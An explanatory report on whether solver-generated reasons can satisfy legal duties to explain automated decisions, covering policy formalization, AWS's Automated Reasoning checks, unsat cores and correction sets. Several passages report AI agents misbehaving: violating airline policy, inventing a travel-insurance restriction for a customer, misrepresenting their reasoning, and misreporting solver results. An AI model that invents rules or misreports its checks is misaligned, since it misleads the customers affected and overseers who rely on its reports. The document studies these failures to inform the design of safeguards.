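# Whether Solver-Generated Reasons Satisfy Legal Duties to Explain Automated Decisions

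## Automated decisions, solvers and the duty to give reasons

A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. Researchers have begun to use solvers to check the decisions of automated systems, including AI agents, against written policy. When a check fails, the solver can identify the rules and facts that conflict, and the system can give the relevant clause to the person it turned down. Credit law, European data protection law and administrative law already require many decision-makers to give reasons, but lawmakers wrote most of these duties without solvers in mind. Whether a solver's output can satisfy them depends on what kind of reason it provides and why the law requires reasons.

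### Rule engines, scoring models and agents

An automated decision is one about a person or a request that software makes, or largely determines, without a person deciding the case. For example, a bank's program might decline a loan, or a recruitment tool might discard an application before anyone at the company has read it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the ICO also concluded that employers did not appreciate this or the safeguards that come with it.

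The simplest software of this sort is a fixed rule engine. Someone at the company writes conditions (for example, refuse a refund if the request comes more than 24 hours after booking), and the program applies them. The same inputs always give the same result, and a log can show which condition produced it.

A statistical scoring model has no such conditions. A training procedure fits the model to past cases, the model turns a new applicant's data into a number, and the lender picks a cut-off. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, calls a model interpretable if a person with some expertise can follow how it works. Logistic regression qualifies because it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Large neural networks are not interpretable in this sense, and engineers usually attach a further program to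 describe them, an approach known as explainable AI. The program might fit a simpler model around the case in question, assign each input a share of the result (an age of 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection), or look for a change to the inputs that would reverse the result (at 50 or younger, the applicant would have got the loan).

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by cancelling a booking, and the company writes its instructions in ordinary language. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* points out that people can describe a task to such a system much less specifically than traditional programming allows, so the system may misinterpret them. *NOMOS* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the company puts its policy into the agent's standing instructions and relies on the agent to comply. On a benchmark of airline customer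 service, 66.3% of the actions by which one agent changed something, such as a booking, broke the policy. That agent's model had 26 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026, so the figure does not carry over to the strongest agents. The rate fell to 36.8% under a more permissive reading of a single clause, on confirmation, so much of what counted as a violation depended on how that clause was read.

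Failures like these are a reason to use a gate, a check that allows or blocks an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. Some gates use another language model to apply the policy as a checklist. Others translate the policy into formulas and run a solver at each step.

### What a solver does

Z3, from Microsoft, is the solver that appears most often in this work. A user gives it statements, and it looks for values that make all of them true. The statements are satisfiable if such values exist and unsatisfiable if they don't. Z3 can answer "sat", "unsat" or "unknown", according to Microsoft's *Basic Commands*. After "sat", it can also return a model, which is one set of values that makes all the statements true.

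An airline might allow a refund only if the customer asks within 24 hours of booking, and a customer might ask after 30 hours. Here *h* is the number of hours since booking, and *R* means "the airline pays the refund".

- Rule: if *R*, then *h* ≤ 24
- Fact: *h* = 30

These two statements are satisfiable because both can be true if *R* is false, meaning the airline keeps the money. If an agent proposes to pay, the gate adds *R* as a third statement. The rule then requires *h* to be at most 24, but the fact sets it at 30, and no value of *h* satisfies both. The solver returns "unsat" and the gate blocks the payment.

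The same run is also a proof. A conclusion follows from a set of statements exactly when those statements, together with the denial of the conclusion, are unsatisfiable. Here the conclusion is "the airline does not pay", and its denial is "the airline pays". The "unsat" result therefore proves that, given this rule and this fact, the only possible result is no refund. With hundreds of rules instead of one, the solver can also return an unsat core, a subset of the statements that cannot all be true together, and a named clause comes from this core.

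A "sat" result is weaker, and it is easy to read too much into it. If the fact is changed to 20 hours, the solver returns "sat" both for paying the refund and for refusing it, because the rule sets a condition for refunds but doesn't make them mandatory. A gate that allows any satisfiable action would therefore allow the refusal. If the agent then cited the 24-hour clause as its reason, the citation would be wrong, although no check had failed. For some kinds of arithmetic, no procedure can settle every case, so the solver may return "unknown". The designer has to decide what the gate does then, and if it refuses, no rule supports the refusal.

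An "unsat" result is also not always an independent finding. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) applies Z3 and language models to financial regulation, where "unsat" means that the facts of a case are incompatible with the lawful conditions. The system is designed to reach "unsat", so if the solver returns "sat", the system regenerates or adjusts the formulas until the solver returns "unsat". This is a sensible way to model a known violation, but the final proof shows that the formulas fit an outcome that was already known. It would be a mistake to present that proof as the reason anyone reached the outcome.

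### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

An explanation is an account of how or why a decision came about, while a justification is an account of why the governing rules permit or require it. People blur the two in ordinary speech, and some legal writers treat one as part of the other. For example, *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) treats an explanation as the part of a justification that identifies the factors behind a decision, and the rest as an account of why the decision is right and just. Górski separates them more sharply, using a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a result and how they defend it. People expect a judgment to rest on the law, not to describe the brain activity that produced it.

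In the refund case, the explanation is that the agent drafted a refund, the gate tested the draft against the fare rules and blocked it, and the agent wrote to the customer to refuse. The justification is that the fare rules allow refunds only within 24 hours, and the customer asked after 30 hours.

Now suppose that the agent never drafted a refund. It mistook the ticket for a cheaper class that is never refundable, and refused on that ground without any check. The same justification would still hold, since the customer was in fact too late, but it would be a false report of what happened. A reason is faithful if it accurately reports what produced the decision. This one is sound but not faithful. It is a post-hoc reason, meaning that it was constructed after the decision.

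How much the two accounts differ depends on the software. With a rule engine they are nearly the same, because the program applied the condition that the company would cite in its defence. With a scoring model they can differ widely. "Your age contributed 40% towards the rejection" may be an excellent explanation, but as a justification it could be closer to an admission of wrongdoing. Scholars also dispute whether explainable-AI methods show a model's reasons in any proper sense. Zerilli has defended the idea, as have Baum and colleagues, but Graff argues against it in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*.

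Agents add a further problem because they write fluent reasons whether or not those reasons have any basis. In a transcript from *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a customer with a family emergency asks an airline's agent for a full refund. The agent correctly lists why the reservation does not qualify. A few turns later, it tells the customer that travel insurance "can only be added at the time of booking", a restriction it made up. Both statements read like policy citations, and the customer has no way to tell which one is invented. Earlier research had found the same pattern in models' accounts of their own reasoning. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which language models' step-by-step reasoning systematically misrepresented what had driven their answers.

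Górski wants a justification to set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and to connect them in a logical chain. A solver's output, which gives a rule, a fact and a proof that they exclude the refund, comes much closer to this than a table of weights does. Górski also wants the person to receive something they can act on, in its legal and social context, and a proof alone does not provide that.

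### What the law wants reasons for

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues asked what purposes reason-giving serves in law, and then whether explanations of machine learning could serve them.

Some of the purposes of giving reasons concern the decision itself. An official who has to write reasons tends to work more slowly and carefully, and to avoid results that would be hard to defend. Written reasons also help colleagues catch errors beforehand and reviewers catch them on appeal. Stating the ground for a decision helps show that it was not discriminatory, but only if the stated ground was the real one.

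Other purposes concern the person subject to the decision. It is hard to rebut a decision, or to judge whether an appeal is worthwhile, without knowing its basis. Reasons matter even where no appeal exists, since giving them treats the person as someone entitled to an explanation. Reasons also support legitimacy. People accept rules and decisions more readily when reasons come with them, and a decision-maker who has given a reason is to some extent bound by it next time, because a reason is typically "a rule, principle, standard, norm, or maxim broader than the decision itself", a phrase the study takes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman-Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2024), a longer version of the study, sorts these purposes by whether they serve the decision-maker, the decision subject, or the system as a whole.

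They judge machine learning harshly. They argue that the duty to give reasons cannot improve a model's decisions as it improves a clerk's, because a model does not take more care when an explanation will follow. They allow for some effect on designers and deployers, but expect it to be small. The usual methods produce approximations, which are more like clues for an engineer than grounds a layperson could contest, and the company supplying them often has interests opposed to the applicant's. They also doubt that a machine's explanation can express respect for anyone. They think it serves only the purpose of authority well, which alarms them because an explanation can earn trust the system does not deserve. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with a placebic justification, which has the form of a reason but no content.

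The complaint about approximation mostly doesn't apply to solvers, at least where the solver's check really did decide the case, because the "unsat" is the check itself and not a second model's guess at it. It is less clear whether the point about care applies. Having to give reasons puts no pressure on a solver, but people write the rules, and a manager who knows that customers will see a clause quoted back at them has some incentive to draft it properly. The worry about authority seems, if anything, worse for solvers, because "The system has proved that you are not eligible" is hard to argue with, even when the number of hours is wrong.

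That kind of mistake is central to contesting a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate it from recourse, which means helping people change their circumstances so as to get a better result. Telling the customer to ask sooner next time is recourse. To overturn the present refusal, the customer needs evidence that it was wrong, and they identify three kinds:

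- equally good models disagree about the person
- the system used incorrect facts
- the system neglected evidence that should have overruled the result

A formal reason helps with incorrect facts, because it shows "30 hours" to someone who may have a receipt showing 20. It helps much less with neglected evidence. If the airline itself had cancelled the flight and nobody had written a rule for that, the solver would produce the same proof. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale with the point that even an accurate reason explains little to someone who has no way of using it to challenge the decision or get the data put right.

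Discrimination is harder still, because the fault may lie in the rule. In November 2026 the US Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records, which lenders use in underwriting, can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If a lender required twelve months of rent history, a solver could confirm that an applicant has only nine, but this would not show whether the requirement works as a stand-in for race.

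### Three bodies of law

US credit law requires a creditor that refuses an applicant, or treats the applicant less favourably, to give its reasons in an adverse-action notice. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*) and gives them ways to contest the result. Administrative law requires public authorities to give reasons for many of their decisions. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, which discusses this duty for EU bodies, calls it a useful starting point for automated administration but unclear in several respects.

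In the refund case, the solver proved that the refusal follows from the encoded rule and the recorded fact. If a legal duty to give reasons applied to that refusal, what more might it require?

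## Turning written rules and case facts into formulas

The refund proof started from a rule and a fact, which somebody had to translate into a form that a solver could process. This is called formalization. A company translates its policy once, in advance, and its software translates each person's words or file when a case arrives. The solver uses only these translations, so a mistake in either one carries over into the reason for the decision.

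### A nurse and a clause about stable employment

Suppose a lender's written policy requires applicants to be in stable employment. A solver cannot test for "stable", so whoever formalizes the clause has to choose a condition it can test. They might create a variable for the number of months in the current job and require at least 12.

- Rule: if the lender approves the loan, then *monthsInCurrentJob* ≥ 12

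A nurse applies who worked without a break for ten years and then moved straight to a new post eight months ago. The software reads her file and fills in the variable.

- Fact: *monthsInCurrentJob* = 8

If the lender's agent proposes to approve the loan, the solver returns "unsat" because 8 is less than 12, and the gate blocks the approval. The proof is valid, but the written policy required stable employment, which she has on most ordinary readings. The solver never received the ten years because no variable represented them. If the lender tells her that she lacks stable employment, it is telling her something false.

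Another drafter might have counted months of continuous work, which for the nurse comes to 128. Nobody can have been in their current job for longer than they have been continuously in work, so everyone who passes the current-job test also passes the continuous-work test. A school-leaver three months into a first job fails both, and someone with five years in the same post passes both. The results differ only for people like the nurse, who pass just the continuous-work test because they changed jobs recently, and a short list of test cases could easily leave those people out.

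The lender might reply that it always meant 12 months in the current job. In that case the formula is right but the written clause describes the rule poorly, so citing the clause would still mislead her about what she failed. Either way, somebody decided what "stable" means, and the solver's output does not show that decision. People with legal training also make such choices differently. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Witt and colleagues in which legally trained coders worked on the Australian Copyright Act. Their versions differed unless they had first agreed on what the main terms meant.

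### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service that performs both translations. It is called Automated Reasoning checks, and it tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the customer supplies a document such as a staff handbook, and the service extracts variables and rules from it. It writes the rules in a subset of SMT-LIB, a standard notation for solvers that puts the operator first. One of AWS's examples concerns parental leave:

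`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

In words, if an employee is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, then the employee is eligible for parental leave. AWS recommends this if-then form for most rules. A rule that states only `eligibleForParentalLeave` would make everyone eligible.

Like the refund rule, this one can establish that someone is eligible but not that someone is ineligible. If a chatbot told an employee with eight months' service that she could not take leave, the rule alone would not support the answer. Most readers of a handbook would assume that it did, because "employees with more than 12 months' service may take leave" normally implies that others may not. The formalization has to state that exclusion explicitly.

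In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe how the service handles longer documents. It cuts the text into spans. A language model translates each span and repairs any formulas the software rejects. The service then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

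Few customers will read that many rules, so the service also generates a fidelity report. The report breaks the source into numbered statements and links each rule and variable to the statements that support it. It also scores, from 0 to 1, how much of the document the rules cover and how closely they match it. In the lender's case, the report would show the 12-month rule next to the words "stable employment", and a careful reader might question the source of the 12-month figure.

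The service then translates the case facts. Suppose an employee writes that she is full-time and has been there for 18 months, and asks whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot says yes. The service turns her statement into premises (*isFullTime* is true, *tenureMonths* is 18) and the chatbot's answer into a claim (*eligibleForParentalLeave* is true). AWS says the written description of each variable affects accuracy more than anything else. If the description of *tenureMonths* is vague, a model may not convert "2 years" into 24.

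Several language models translate the same text independently, and a solver compares the results. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations agree in meaning, and the customer sets the minimum score. According to An and colleagues, all three models must agree by default. This catches misreadings that only one model makes. It would not help the nurse, since all three models would correctly enter 8 and the score would be 1.0.

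The solver then tests the claim against the rules, and the service returns one or more of these results:

| Result | Meaning | What the service returns with it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises prove the claim | Supporting rules and an example in which the claim is true |
| Invalid | The rules and premises rule the claim out | The rules that the claim contradicts |
| Satisfiable | The claim may be true or false, depending on facts nobody gave | One scenario of each kind |
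| Impossible | The premises conflict with each other or with the rules, or the rules conflict among themselves | Conflicting rules |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few models agree on a translation | Up to two competing readings |
| Too complex | The input exceeds the service's capacity | No rules or scenarios |
| No translations | Some or all of the text does not fit the policy's variables | No rules or scenarios |

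Each rule comes with an identifier and the version of the policy it belongs to, so a company can trace a result to a rule, then use the fidelity report to trace that rule to a sentence in its own handbook.

A "satisfiable" result can show that an answer is right in one scenario and wrong in another. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in low season, and a chatbot says no. This is correct if she pays without credits, because the total is $35.75. But visitors can also buy discounted credits. Using them caps her discount at 25% but lowers the total to about $35.34, which she can afford. The service returned "satisfiable" with both scenarios, while two Claude models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer as correct.

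A "valid" result covers only what the service could translate. AWS gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it could not translate, and AWS tells customers to treat that as a warning. A person who receives only the result and the rule number would not see the warning.

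### What the 99% figure measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In their paper on the service, An and colleagues report a figure above 99% for something narrower, which they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong "valid" results ÷ all decisions)

The researchers took questions about policy documents, each with an answer that holds only under certain conditions, and created faulty answers by removing conditions, reversing conclusions or merging contradictory answers. This gave 563 question-and-answer pairs, which they ran three times each, for 1,689 decisions. The service wrongly returned "valid" ten times, so its soundness was 99.4%.

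The service's accuracy, the share of its decisions that were right, was 42.4%. It recognized only 14.9% of correct answers as valid. Of the answers it called valid, 94.4% were correct. A checker that never returned "valid" would score 100% for soundness, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. With one translation instead of three, the service recognized 28.0% of correct answers, but its soundness fell to 98.4%.

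They defend the trade-off by arguing that wrongly approving an answer does more harm than wrongly rejecting one, since a company can revise a rejected answer or pass it to staff. That is reasonable for a company checking a chatbot, but less reassuring for someone whose application a gate has just blocked. If an agent proposes to approve a loan and the check wrongly returns "invalid", the error does not reduce soundness. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence about the reasons attached to such refusals. It is more relevant when the chatbot says "you are not eligible" and the service confirms that statement as valid.

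The policies in this test had no human review. In a separate case study on Ryanair's refund policy, several person-hours of review raised soundness from 96.8% to 100%, and the share of correct answers that the service recognized from 25% to 45.5%. The study had only 62 test items, and the reviewers held out only about a third of them from the revision process. One error they found is typical of written policies. The document first says that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and much later lists exceptions, such as passengers denied boarding. The automatic translation made both rules absolute. When someone asked about a passenger denied boarding, the service returned "impossible" and named the two conflicting rules, whereas a refusal that quoted only the general rule would have looked sound.

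### How often translation goes wrong

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) tested translation on real non-disclosure agreements. Five language models turned contract clauses into logic, and Z3 then determined whether another statement followed from the clause, contradicted it or did neither. Z3's answers were right 74.5% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the translation, and 42.1% to 60.3% of the time with the other four models. Always answering "neither" would have scored 48%. Stronger models have since been released, so these rates are probably out of date, but the kinds of error are still informative.

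The most common error, with every model, was to omit from the formulas something needed to prove a statement that did follow from the clause. Models also invented premises. One translation of a clause about returning materials on request added permissions and continuing obligations. An invented premise is worse than a missing one for a notice of reasons, because the solver may then output a rule that nobody wrote as a ground for refusal.

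Legal language itself causes some of the difficulty. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, they found 71 that the original annotators had marked as following from the contract even though the inference relied on unstated assumptions. Their own two annotators agreed on 81% of labels.

They also asked the models to run the solver themselves and report the result. In 15.3% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the model, the reported answer differed from the result of an actual run. A company that wants to cite a solver's result therefore needs the solver's own log rather than an agent's report.

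Human readers miss translation errors too. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a language model translated four legal statements into code. A reviewer accepted three of the translations as correct, all of them wrong. One contained a check that could never fail. The model also left out time unless told to include it, although legal statements nearly always apply to some period.

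### Same verdict, different rule

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows why running some cases and checking the results is not enough to test a formalization. It examines translations that get the same solver verdict as a reference translation but are not equivalent to it. Two formulas are equivalent if no set of values makes one true and the other false, and a solver can check this directly by searching for such values. For the lender's two formulas, it would find someone with 8 months in the current job and 128 months of continuous work.

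Their benchmark contains 950 language-model translations of 197 problems. Of these translations, 260 had the right verdict but were not equivalent to the reference. They then measured how well different checks could tell good translations from bad ones. Each check's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen good translation above a randomly chosen bad one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

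- The solver's verdict alone scored 0.500. This had to be so, because the verdict was the same for both groups.
- A vote among five translations scored 0.863.
- A language model that they trained for the task, using a solver to label its examples, scored 0.961.

The trained model needs no reference formula when in use, which matters because a company formalizing its policy for the first time has none. But its score fell as low as 0.642 on problems written in unfamiliar logical styles. It also learned to predict agreement with a reference, which can differ from agreement with what the author meant. If the lender's reference formula requires 12 months in the current job, a formula with a perfect score would still deny the nurse a loan. On a set of disputed cases, a panel of language models judged what the text meant, and the trained model matched the panel's majority less well (0.679) than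 an ordinary language model acting as judge (0.778).

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) compares formalizations with one another rather than with a reference. Nine language models each formalized ten provisions of EU law, including the GDPR's Article 22 on automated decisions. A solver then searched for cases on which two versions gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. A careful project would probably see less disagreement, because the models had only the text of each provision, without the guidance and case law that a lawyer would consult.

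Another language model turned some of the disagreements into short stories for a lawyer to judge. In one, a company sells police a system that infers people's race from their faces. Four formalizations of the EU's AI Act prohibited this and four did not, because they encoded an exception for law enforcement differently. Commentators on the Act disagree about the same exception. Comparing formalizations is a practical way to find applicants like the nurse before they apply, but it misses mistakes that the formalizations share. In a story about an unfair gym contract, two of the three models had encoded the same definition incorrectly, so comparing those two could not reveal the error.

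### Translating the formula back

Another check also needs no reference. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had a language model formalize a rule, translate the formula back into English, and formalize the translation from scratch. A solver then tested whether the two formulas were equivalent. They ran this check with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas statutes.

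The two formulas matched on the first attempt for 44.7% to 67.1% of rules, depending on the model and the subject. When they did not match, a language model identified the step that had lost the meaning, and the system redid that step, up to three times. This raised the match rate to between 78.9% and 85.7%. The rate reached 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife when GPT-5.2 translated the rules and Claude diagnosed the errors. The rules that no repair method fixed tended to have exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depended on another variable, all of which are common in eligibility rules.

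A match is some evidence of a good translation, but it is unclear how strong that evidence is. One of the researchers judged 25 formalizations without seeing the solver's results and found a minor flaw in 1 of the 14 that had matched and 3 of the 11 that had not, but none was badly wrong. On Singh and colleagues' harder test, where every translation already had the right verdict, translating back scored only 0.578. Their result deserves more weight because it rests on 488 translations rather than 25, at least for the errors that ordinary testing misses.

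More repair would also not catch a condition that the first translation drops, such as "at least 12 months in the current job". The English version would lack the condition too, so the second formula would match the first, however many times the round trip was repeated.

### Agent instructions as policy code

For AI agents, the source text is often a set of working instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that the instructions and the formal policy should lead to the same decision in every case, but that nobody can check this directly because ordinary language is ambiguous. It adds that existing systems usually use a language model to translate the instructions and do not validate the result.

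Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, add checks to rules that a language model writes in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access permissions. A conventional program looks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and another language model judges whether the rules match the original meaning. They tested this on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records, for which an earlier team had coded 23 rules by hand. When they replayed recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks without safeguards, the new rules blocked all 89 runs in which the agent had tried to change a record.

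That could mean excellent enforcement or a policy that blocks everything. The test could not distinguish the two because it measured how much of the policy the rules enforced, not whether agents could still do their work. Across all the recordings, the most frequent blocks came from rules requiring the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before making a change. In *NOMOS*, it had already made a large difference how strictly a confirmation requirement was read.

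The reason for a block can also come from outside the written policy. In this log, a rule whose name begins with "5_9", like a section number, blocked actions 280 times, but it came from the code of an earlier team's tools. Mondl and colleagues label every rule with its origin, so a reader of the log can see where it came from. Without the label, an agent could easily present the rule to someone as section 5.9 of the policy.

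*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a system from Microsoft Research, reduces the amount that people have to review. In one version, a language model writes a formal specification of the policy, then the code that checks an agent's actions, and then a proof that the code matches the specification. A computer verifies the proof, so a person needs to check only the specification, not the code, against the written policy. The proof does not cover mistakes in extracting the case facts.

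*Confidently Wrong* (2026) relies mainly on tests for that comparison. Subject experts write ordinary and unusual cases with the correct answers, and the rules must pass them all before the system goes live. For the lender, one case with an applicant who had just changed jobs would be enough, if someone thought to include it.

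## How a solver finds a conflict, and why one refusal can have several

Even a lender that has formalized its rules correctly may have a choice about what to tell an applicant, because one person can fail several rules at once. Suppose the lender has three rules:

- R1: if the lender approves the loan, debt payments are at most 43% of income
- R2: if the lender approves the loan, the credit score is at least 620
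- R3: if the lender approves the loan, the applicant has at least 12 months in the current job or has a co-signer, someone who promises to repay if the applicant doesn't

One applicant's file contains four facts:

- F1: her debt payments are 48% of her income
- F2: her credit score is 605
- F3: she has been in her current job for eight months
- F4: she has no co-signer

When an agent proposes to approve the loan, the gate adds the approval as statement A, gets "unsat" and blocks it. The applicant fails all three rules, but any one failure is enough to prove that the lender may not approve. The reason she receives depends on which conflict the software picks.

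### Three minimal cores in one file

Let *S* be the set of all eight statements. Any contradictory subset of *S* is an unsat core, even *S* itself, though that is not a helpful one. A core *C* is minimal if it stops being contradictory when any one statement goes. In other words, for every statement *c* in *C*, the set *C* without *c* is satisfiable. Researchers usually call this a minimal unsatisfiable subset, or MUS. The loan has three:

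- the debt core, {R1, F1, A}
- the score core, {R2, F2, A}
- the job core, {R3, F3, F4, A}

The job core needs both facts because R3 lets a co-signer make up for a short time in the job. Removing a fact from the set leaves its value open, and the solver may fill in any value that avoids a contradiction. Without F4, the solver can fill in a co-signer, and the approval then satisfies R3.

A minimal core does not always have the fewest statements. The job core has four and the other two have three each, but all three are minimal because removing any statement from a core leaves statements that no longer conflict.

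### Finding a core by deletion

The simplest way to find a minimal core is to take statements out one at a time. After each removal, the solver checks whether the remaining statements still contradict one another. If they do, the statement stays out. If they don't, it goes back in. With the statements in the order R1, R2, R3, F1, F2, F3, F4, A, the loan goes like this:

| Statement taken out | Statements left | Solver's answer | What happens |
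|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | R2, R3, F1, F2, F3, F4, A | unsat | R1 stays out |
| R2 | R3, F1, F2, F3, F4, A | unsat | R2 stays out |
| R3 | F1, F2, F3, F4, A | sat | R3 goes back |
| F1 | R3, F2, F3, F4, A | unsat | F1 stays out |
| F2 | R3, F3, F4, A | unsat | F2 stays out |
| F3 | R3, F4, A | sat | F3 goes back |
| F4 | R3, F3, A | sat | F4 goes back |
| A | R3, F3, F4 | sat | A goes back |

This leaves the job core. The result is always minimal, because a statement goes back only if the remaining statements are satisfiable. Later steps can only shrink the set, and every subset of a satisfiable set is satisfiable, so the statement is still needed for the conflict at the end.

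The testing order determines which core remains. If the algorithm tests R3 and R2 before R1, it leaves both out, because the debt conflict is still there each time. It then has to put R1 back, and the result is the debt core. As long as the algorithm tests the rules before the facts, the applicant hears only about the last rule tested.

In practice the order may come from a library that nobody at the lender has read. CPMpy, a Python library for problems of this kind, has several methods for finding cores. Its basic deletion function first tries to remove the statements that mention the most variables. R3 mentions three (approval, months and co-signer) and R1 and R2 mention two each, so the function removes R3, then R1, and leaves the score core. The library also has a version of QuickXplain, a 2004 algorithm that treats the order of the statements as a ranking and gives priority to those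 near the top. On the same list, QuickXplain returns the debt core. Plain deletion, CPMpy's deletion and QuickXplain therefore give this applicant three different correct reasons from the same input.

Deletion also runs after the gate has received the solver's result. The solver may have reached "unsat" through the credit score, but the later runs may leave only the job core. The letter would then give a valid ground for the refusal, but not the conflict the solver found when it blocked the approval.

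### What solvers return by default

Most solvers run the deletion algorithm only on request. According to *SMT Solver Outputs*, a tutorial for cvc5, another widely used solver, an unsat core "is not guaranteed to be minimal". Solvers generally try to keep the core small, but without extra checks. Z3 does not minimize by default either. Its *Add note about minimized unsat cores to C API docs* names two settings that turn minimization on and warns that it takes more computation. Even optional minimization is an advance, since *Minimal unsatisfiable core extraction for SMT*, by Guthmann, Strichman and Trostanetski, reported that no publicly available solver of this type produced minimal cores at the time.

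A few surplus statements in a core are harmless to a programmer looking for a bug, but they can mislead an applicant who reads them in a letter. For example, {R1, F1, F4, A} is a valid core for the loan, although F4 plays no part in the contradiction. A letter based on this core could wrongly suggest that a co-signer would have got the applicant past the debt limit.

A core can also leave out a statement that matters. Under the standard for the solver language, SMT-LIB (2026), a core can list only the statements that the programmer has labelled, although the solver still uses the others. If the lender's programmer labels only the facts, the core for the debt conflict is just F1, with no rule to cite. If R1, F1 and A all lack labels, the solver can correctly return an empty list, since those three already contradict one another. According to the standard, this feature is for leaving out statements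 that the user is sure are consistent, so that the core shows only the other statements that contribute to the conflict. Anyone who relies on cores to supply reasons has to check that every rule has a label.

### Correction sets

A minimal core identifies one conflict, but the applicant may care more about a correction set, whose removal would end every conflict. A subset *T* of *S* is a correction set if removing *T* from *S* leaves a satisfiable set, and putting any one member of *T* back makes that set contradictory again.

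With all eight statements open to change, the loan has 13 correction sets, and most of them are useless to the applicant. One is {A}, which ends the contradiction by not approving the loan. Another is {R1, R2, R3}, in which the lender gives up all its rules. To get advice for the applicant, the designer has to fix some statements as background and let only the others change. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, build this division into their definitions. If the rules and the approval are fixed, the minimal cores contain only facts: {F1}, {F2} and {F3, F4}. There are two correction sets:

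- {F1, F2, F3}: lower the debt payments, raise the credit score and spend longer in the job
- {F1, F2, F4}: lower the debt payments, raise the credit score and find a co-signer

A letter that gave only the debt core would leave out most of this. The applicant might spend a year paying off debt, apply again and get a second refusal because of her credit score. US credit law requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal, which one minimal core may not cover. Correction sets are closer to showing how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is information the EU Court of Justice has pointed to.

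Cores and correction sets describe the same conflicts in different ways. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. The correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal cores, and the minimal cores are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the correction sets. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) states this relationship, which goes back to work by Reiter in 1987.

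If the applicant changes some facts but leaves one minimal core untouched, that core is still contradictory and the refusal stands. If she changes at least one fact in every minimal core, no contradiction remains, because any contradictory set contains a minimal core. Conversely, every minimal core shares at least one statement with every correction set. Otherwise the core would lie entirely among the statements left after the correction, which are consistent.

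In the loan example, the correction sets {F1, F2, F3} and {F1, F2, F4} each contain one fact from each of the conflicts {F1}, {F2} and {F3, F4}. The conflicts can be derived from the correction sets in the same way. F1 is in both correction sets, so it is a conflict by itself, and so is F2. F3 is only in the first set and F4 is only in the second, so they form a conflict only together.

The duality also gives a way to search for cores. Deletion on the full list, in the order of the table, finds the job core. Permanently removing F3 and running deletion again finds the score core. Removing F2 as well and running it again finds the debt core. Once F1 is also removed, the solver returns "sat", and the permanently removed facts, {F1, F2, F3}, form a correction set.

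### How many cores there can be, and what they cost to find

Eight statements have 256 subsets. For the 1,467 rules that AWS's service extracted from one long document, the number of subsets has 442 digits. Finding one minimal core is manageable even then, since deletion needs only one check per statement. But a refusal can have so many minimal cores that finding them all may not be manageable. Suppose a lender turns down anyone with five or more of ten warning signs, and an applicant has all ten. Any five signs are enough for the refusal, so it has 252 minimal cores. If the threshold were ten signs out of twenty, the refusal of an applicant with all twenty would have 184,756.

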